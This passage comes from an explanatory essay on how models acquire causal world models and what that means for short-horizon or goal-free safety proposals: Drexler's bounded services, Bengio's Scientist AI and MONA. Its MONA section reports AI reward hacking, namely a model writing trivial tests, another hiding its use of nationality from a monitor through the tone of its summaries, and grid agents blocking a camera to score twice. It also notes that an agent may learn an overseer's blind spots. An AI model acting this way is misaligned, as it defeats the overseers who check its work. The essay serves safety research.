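The networks that fitted ellipses predicted orbits more accurately, which Liu and colleagues attribute to their greater resistance to noise. An engineer who chose the context length by predictive accuracy would therefore have ended up with Kepler's account. (The context length limits how far back a network can look, which is separate from how far ahead an agent's goals reach.)

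Liu and colleagues showed that a transformer can represent the force, but their test was easier than the original. Every orbit had the same star and the same time step, so the force depended only on the planet's position, and the network never had to infer a mass. They also used linear probes rather than fine-tuning the networks on forces, so it is unclear whether their short-context network would pass the test that the original network failed. They speculate that a network that has the force law would cope better with conditions unlike its training.

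### When deployment separates what training merged

Dalla Riva uses his excess-loss theorem to predict how a model will fail outside its training conditions. Suppose an encoding is the simplest one with no excess loss in training, and it merges two states that the model has to distinguish once people use it. If the states have probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the excess loss in use is at least

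$$(\pi_1+\pi_2)\;\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\mathrm{JS}(c)\right]$$

where $\mathrm{JS}(c)$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two states' next-word probabilities in context $c$, and the average runs over the contexts in which people use the model.

The exam model merges warfarin and apixaban because it trained only on questions about bleeding. A hospital where a third of patients take each drug might ask the model whether vitamin K would reverse the drug's effect. The two drugs have opposite answers, so the divergence is 1 bit, and the model's excess loss averages at least two-thirds of a bit per question, even if its training loss was as low as possible. If only one question in ten concerned vitamin K, the average excess would be at least 0.067 bits, which is easy to overlook.

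Training does not determine which mistake the model will make either. One version could answer as if every such patient took warfarin, and another as if they all took apixaban, and both would have the same training loss. Dalla Riva therefore expects separately trained models to disagree more in unfamiliar conditions.

He tested these predictions on very small transformers trained on English, French and German. Their loss was higher on Italian and Finnish, which they had never seen, and higher still on the Voynich manuscript, a medieval text in an undeciphered script. Disagreement between the models rose in the same order. These results agree with the theory but are weak evidence for it, because almost any account of learning predicts that a model will do worse on languages it has not seen. The test also doesn't show that merged states caused the errors.

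His proposed repair is to add tasks that separate the merged states, as engineers can do in a second stage of training. Let $\sigma_0^2$ measure how strongly the original tasks separate two states, and $\sigma_1^2$ how strongly the new tasks do. If the new tasks make up a share $\alpha$ of training, the combined separation is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\sigma_0^2 + \alpha\,\sigma_1^2$$

Suppose a network keeps a distinction between states only if its training tasks separate them by more than 0.01 on average. If the original tasks do not separate the states at all and the new ones separate them by 0.5, the new tasks must make up more than 2% of training for the network to keep the distinction.

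Dalla Riva tried this with labels showing whether the brackets in a Lisp passage were balanced. The loss on the labels fell from 25.6 with no labelled code in training to 0.19 when all the code was labelled. On his earlier bracket test, which used no labels, he let models with different training mixes compete, and the more successful mixes produced more successors. Over 25 generations, the average share of code with brackets in the mixes rose from 47% to 89%. Developers who keep whichever models do best on their evaluations could repair a gap in the same way, if the evaluations test for it.

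The test without labels changed the original training mix instead of retraining a finished model, although Dalla Riva presents this as a model of later training. Repairing a finished model may be harder, as Park found when trying to add new cities to a network's map.

### Cause and correlation

Some gaps remain no matter how many observations a model receives. This matters especially if "world model" means knowledge of the results of actions.

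Suppose half the patients in a hospital's records have low levels of a hormone. Of these patients, 70% have a certain illness, compared with 10% of the others, so 40% of all patients are ill. At least three explanations fit these records equally well, but they lead to different predictions about what would happen if doctors gave everyone a supplement that kept the hormone at a normal level.

| Explanation | Ill among patients recorded with a normal level | Ill if everyone takes the supplement |
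|---|---|---|
| The low level causes the illness | 10% | 10% |
| The illness lowers the level | 10% | 40% |
| Something else causes both | 10% | 40% |

The first column is a conditional probability, $P(\text{ill} \mid \text{normal})$. The second is the probability after an *intervention*, an action that sets the level from outside, written $P(\text{ill} \mid do(\text{normal}))$. A model that predicts the records perfectly gives the first probability correctly, but it may represent any of the three explanations, or none. A million more records would make the 10% and the 70% more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

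### Good decisions under many interventions

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that makes good decisions after enough different interventions must have learned an approximate *causal model*. A causal model specifies what affects what and with what probabilities.

In the theorem, the agent makes a single decision that does not affect its environment, such as classifying a patient. Between decisions, an intervention may set a variable to a fixed value or change it by a fixed rule, and the theorem also allows random mixtures of interventions. The agent knows which intervention or mixture applies.

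In the hormone example, suppose the agent has to guess whether a patient is ill without seeing the hormone level. It knows that someone has set the level low with probability $p$ and normal otherwise. If the low level causes the illness, the chance that the patient is ill is

$$0.7p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.6p$$

and the best guess changes from "well" to "ill" when $p$ passes two-thirds. If the illness lowers the level, the chance stays at 40% whatever $p$ is, and the best guess is always "well". An agent that guesses correctly at every $p$ has therefore revealed whether changing the hormone affects the illness. The proof uses many switching points like this one to work out the causal links and probabilities for everything that influences the agent's success.

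If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall, and the method may miss some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find nearly optimal decisions after an intervention.

The agent needs no long-term goals for this, since each task is a single decision. Richens and colleagues later proved that goals for the next step need not reveal any transition probability in one fixed environment, but they describe the 2024 theorem as similar to their result about long sequences of goals. In both results, the agent faces finely graded choices, which come from mixtures of interventions in the 2024 theorem and from long sequences of goals in the later result. So a wide enough variety of short tasks can require causal knowledge that a few long tasks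 might not require.

However, the agent must do well under a very large variety of conditions, covering every mixture of interventions on the relevant variables. The theorem also excludes tasks in which the agent's action changes the environment, and it doesn't show that ordinary training produces an agent this robust.

### Other people's experiments

Language models learn from passive data, but much of that data describes interventions. Medical journals report trials in which doctors gave a supplement to randomly chosen patients and compared them with the rest. A model is trained to predict the results of these trials as well as ordinary records, so learning whether the supplement works lowers its loss. The model can therefore learn the effect of an action it has never taken.

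What a model has read helps only where someone has run the experiment and described it, or where the answer follows from other experiments. The model also has to recognise that what it has read applies. Vafa and colleagues gave three leading language models of 2025, including OpenAI's o3, a planet's path and ten true values of the force on it, labelled only as "outcomes". The models mostly predicted the other force values poorly, although they had almost certainly read Newton's law of gravitation many times. The test was small, with five solar systems, and newer models may do better.

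### Three remedies

More varied training tasks can close a gap if the new tasks distinguish between explanations that fit the old ones. Questions about vitamin K distinguish between the two blood thinners, and trial reports distinguish between the explanations of the hormone records. A million more questions about bleeding, or a million more records from the same hospital, would not help with either. Someone has to supply the right tasks, so this works best for gaps that engineers can anticipate. Broad collections of text may also close some gaps that nobody anticipated.

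Built-in assumptions can favour one account over another without new data. Limiting the context to two positions favoured Newton's account over Kepler's. Vafa and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Lemos and colleagues in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered the law of gravity from orbits. In the hormone example, if the records gave dates, the assumption that causes come before their effects might rule out an explanation. But an assumption helps only if it is true. A network given only two positions would do badly on a process that depends on earlier events, such as a disease affected by a drug the patient took last month. Liu and colleagues could choose the right context length because they already knew the law they were looking for.

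An agent that runs its own tests can fill gaps in its training data that its designers did not anticipate. Suppose it gives the supplement to 20 patients chosen at random, and two of them fall ill. This result is about 92 times as likely if the low hormone level causes the illness as under either of the other explanations. The agent can therefore use 20 patients to settle a question that it could not settle with a million passive records. If the supplement did not help, the agent would need a different test, such as curing the illness and checking whether the hormone recovers, to choose between the remaining two explanations.

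An agent can test its current account only if it can intervene safely and suspects that the account could be wrong. It must also be able to tell the possible results apart, so if its encoding merges them, it needs further training first. Finally, it needs a reason to run the test, which an agent that treats one patient and then resets would lack.

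## What this means for proposals to build short-horizon or goal-free systems

Some safety researchers see an advantage in agents that have no reason of their own to investigate the world. A system that cares only about its current task, or about nothing at all, has less reason to seek power or deceive people. It could still be useful if training had already given it the knowledge it needs. Three proposals rely on this idea in different ways.

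### Bounded services

Drexler proposes dividing AI work among many services, each with a bounded task. His main example is machine translation. Translating well requires knowledge of chemistry, sport and human motives, because people write about all of them. But Google's translation system had no goal beyond translating the sentence it was given, and Drexler argues that greater intelligence would not broaden that goal.

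The translator's knowledge comes from training on large, general collections of text. Drexler describes a Google network that learned to translate between 12 pairs of languages with no more parameters than a network for one pair, and did nearly as well as the best single-pair networks. Sentences with the same meaning had similar internal representations, whatever their language.

In Drexler's proposal, developers would keep improving services after release by pooling the experience of many copies and retraining them centrally, instead of having the services learn on their own. With 100,000 self-driving cars, experience builds up 100,000 times as fast as with one. If developers fix each new error as soon as one car makes it, any given car has at most about a 1 in 100,000 chance of making it. Drexler also expects developers to reward curiosity during training, then apply the resulting skills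 to bounded tasks. The systems he proposes would therefore get nearly all their knowledge from training, and very little from having their own reasons to learn.

In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 Years*, Drexler judged that his general model still fit AI development quite well, though language models were very different from anything he had anticipated.

### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. It has two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories of cause and effect about the current state of the world and the results of actions, and weights them by how well they explain the observations. The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer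 is true.

They identify three ingredients of agency: intelligence, the ability to act, and goal-directedness. The Scientist AI would have the first, very little of the second and none of the third. For them, a system has a goal if it prefers one outcome to another. An ordinary classifier trained on log loss has no such preference, but a classifier whose training counts one class double does. (If an event in that class happens half the time, the second classifier will learn to report a probability of 67%.)

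The proposed system would also get its knowledge from training. It would treat each statement in its data as something a person said, possibly falsely, and infer the facts behind it, rather than imitate what people write. Bengio and colleagues expect it to need less real data than current models, because simple theories can explain a great deal and the world model can generate further training examples. Their paper describes a research plan rather than a finished system.

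For the hormone records in the previous section, the three explanations predicted that 10%, 40% and 40% of patients would be ill if everyone took the supplement. If such a system gave the three equal probability, it should answer 30%, the average. None of the explanations predicts that figure, but it reflects the system's uncertainty. An ordinary network might instead settle on one explanation for no good reason. More computing power would bring an approximate answer closer to 30%, but only new data could show whether the truth was 10% or 40%. Bengio and colleagues accept this general limit.

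### Foresight from an overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to train agents that act over many steps. MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action partly because of the rewards that come later. MONA strengthens it only according to

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s_i,a_i) = r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

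where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can then learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward through a series of actions that its designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards in each.

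In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning had taught the model to cheat. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA models scored lower on the training reward but higher on separate tests of whether the programs worked. (The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, to leave it room to improve.)

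In the second, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only its summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning beat this score, although a monitor found almost no references to nationality. It had learned to describe English applicants, whom it was supposed to reject, more negatively than Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4 with or without this change.

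The third setting was a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent that first blocked the camera with a box could push both in and collect the reward twice. MONA agents pushed in one box, while agents trained with a longer horizon learned to block the camera.

A MONA language model gets its general knowledge from pretraining. It learns about the later effects of its actions from the overseer, through further training. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with perfect approval scores, a MONA agent would do as well as an optimal long-term planner.

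The overseer therefore also has to judge when information is worth gathering. In the slot-machine example with four turns, an agent trained only on its immediate reward would learn to take the sure payment. It would learn to try the machine first only if the overseer added more to the reward for that play than the 0.10 it loses.

All three proposals assume that a system can know things it has no reason to find out, and the evidence on training supports that assumption. Park's networks learned the locations of cities by training on narrow questions, and predicting the results of single actions can require an accurate model of those actions. So a system can be useful without seeking information for its own ends.

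### A short horizon does not imply ignorance

A system with short-horizon goals may still know a lot. If training supplies knowledge regardless of the agent's goals, we can infer very little from those goals about what it knows.

The knowledge could include facts about the system itself. Text on the web describes how companies train, test and monitor language models, so a model that learns these facts predicts that text better. A translation service might need these facts to translate a paper on AI safety. Its goal would end once it had translated the paper, but it could still know how developers test systems like itself and what those tests tend to miss.

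MONA may even select for some of this knowledge. The agent's reward depends on the overseer's approval, so an agent that knows the overseer's tastes and blind spots can earn more reward. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent still has an incentive to manipulate the source of its approval. Their loan experiment also shows that behaviour is a poor guide to what a model knows. The MONA model read every applicant's nationality before writing its summary, but its decisions gave no sign of this.

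Farquhar and colleagues argue that a MONA agent has no incentive to set up a reward hack for later, even if it knows how. They prove that the agent has an incentive to control only the immediate result of its action and the reward and approval for it. MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, such as writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers.

The approach also fails if the approval depends on outcomes. In another version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the researchers based the approval on whether that decision was right. The model being trained again learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries.

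Bengio and colleagues say the Scientist AI would have "no built-in situational awareness". *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* questions whether a system could predict the world but be unable to model itself. The doubt seems reasonable, because a good theory of a world that contains the system would normally include the system. But the proposal does not depend entirely on the system's ignorance of itself. Bengio and colleagues want the system to understand deceptive agents well enough to predict them. They also suggest asking it to predict an imagined world where it does not exist or has no influence, so that it has no reason to choose an answer for its effects.

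In a later talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that people could trust such a system's confident answers, although it might withhold some of what it knows. So even an honest predictor's answers would not show how much it knew.

Drexler proposes ways to limit what some systems know that do not depend on shortening their goals. Developers could withhold information from a system throughout training and use. He points out that nobody could deduce a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. Developers could also penalise a system for its size and running costs, which would discourage abilities its task does not need.

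Both methods are hard to apply to a model trained on much of the web, because predicting text about AI is part of its task. Removing the documents that state a fact may not stop the model from learning it. GPT-3.5 could often identify Paris from distances and directions to other cities, although no training example named it. Drexler grants that inference can extend what a system knows, but only within limits.

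### Who runs the experiments?

Another objection is that some work requires knowledge nobody has yet, so a useful system may have to experiment. Bengio and colleagues say that exploration is crucial for agents, which rarely start with all the knowledge they need. But they argue that a system can design experiments using only its predictions, without being an agent.

In the hormone example, three equally likely explanations leave the system with 1.58 bits of uncertainty. Another record from the same hospital would not reduce it. Giving the supplement to one randomly chosen patient would reduce it by about 0.08 bits on average, and giving the supplement to 20 would reduce it by about 0.74. The system can calculate these figures without caring about the answer, and a doctor can decide whether to run the trial.

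In an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one reader objected that a system is an agent if people carry out the experiments it suggests, or act on its advice at all. Another replied that how people use a model does not determine whether it is an agent. The second reader seems right about the predictor, since a doctor following its advice does not give it a goal. But the doctor and the predictor together pursue a goal, and someone could replace the doctor with software. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what would achieve a goal, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results.

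Bengio has since put less weight on the absence of agency. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, he agreed that his approach is more compatible with agency than people had realized, and said he could have explained this better.

Keeping a person in charge of every experiment also takes time. The delay may be acceptable for a medical trial that lasts months, but not for a task like an ARC-AGI-3 game, where the player learns the rules through hundreds of small actions.

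Drexler proposes making experimentation a bounded task. He imagines systems that study cancer by running experiments in particular laboratories. Such a system would have an incentive to learn within an episode, since early results could improve its later experiments, but the incentive would end with the project.

His other source of new knowledge, the pooled experience of many copies, helps less here. The copies record only what happens as they do their jobs. If a thousand copies of the seller from the pricing example all charged the uninformative price, pooling their records wouldn't help a developer tell which formula for demand was true. The developer would have to make some of them try another price.

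MONA requires the overseer to see the value of an experiment before anyone runs it. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a move that the program AlphaGo made against the Go grandmaster Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. They think a system trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning such a move, if it could learn it at all. It would have the same difficulty learning to run an experiment that looked pointless to every expert. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation for the sake of safety in much more capable systems, and do not recommend MONA for current ones.

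Engineers could compromise by letting the agent learn from the rewards of its next few steps, and using the overseer's approval only to judge what comes after. The agent could then discover the value of short experiments that the overseer had underrated. In the grid, a longer horizon tended to improve performance but also made blocking the camera more likely. When the researchers made the camera harder to block, they could lengthen the horizon further before agents learned to block it. Outside a toy problem, engineers would not know how many steps the shortest trick of this kind takes, so they would have to choose the horizon cautiously.
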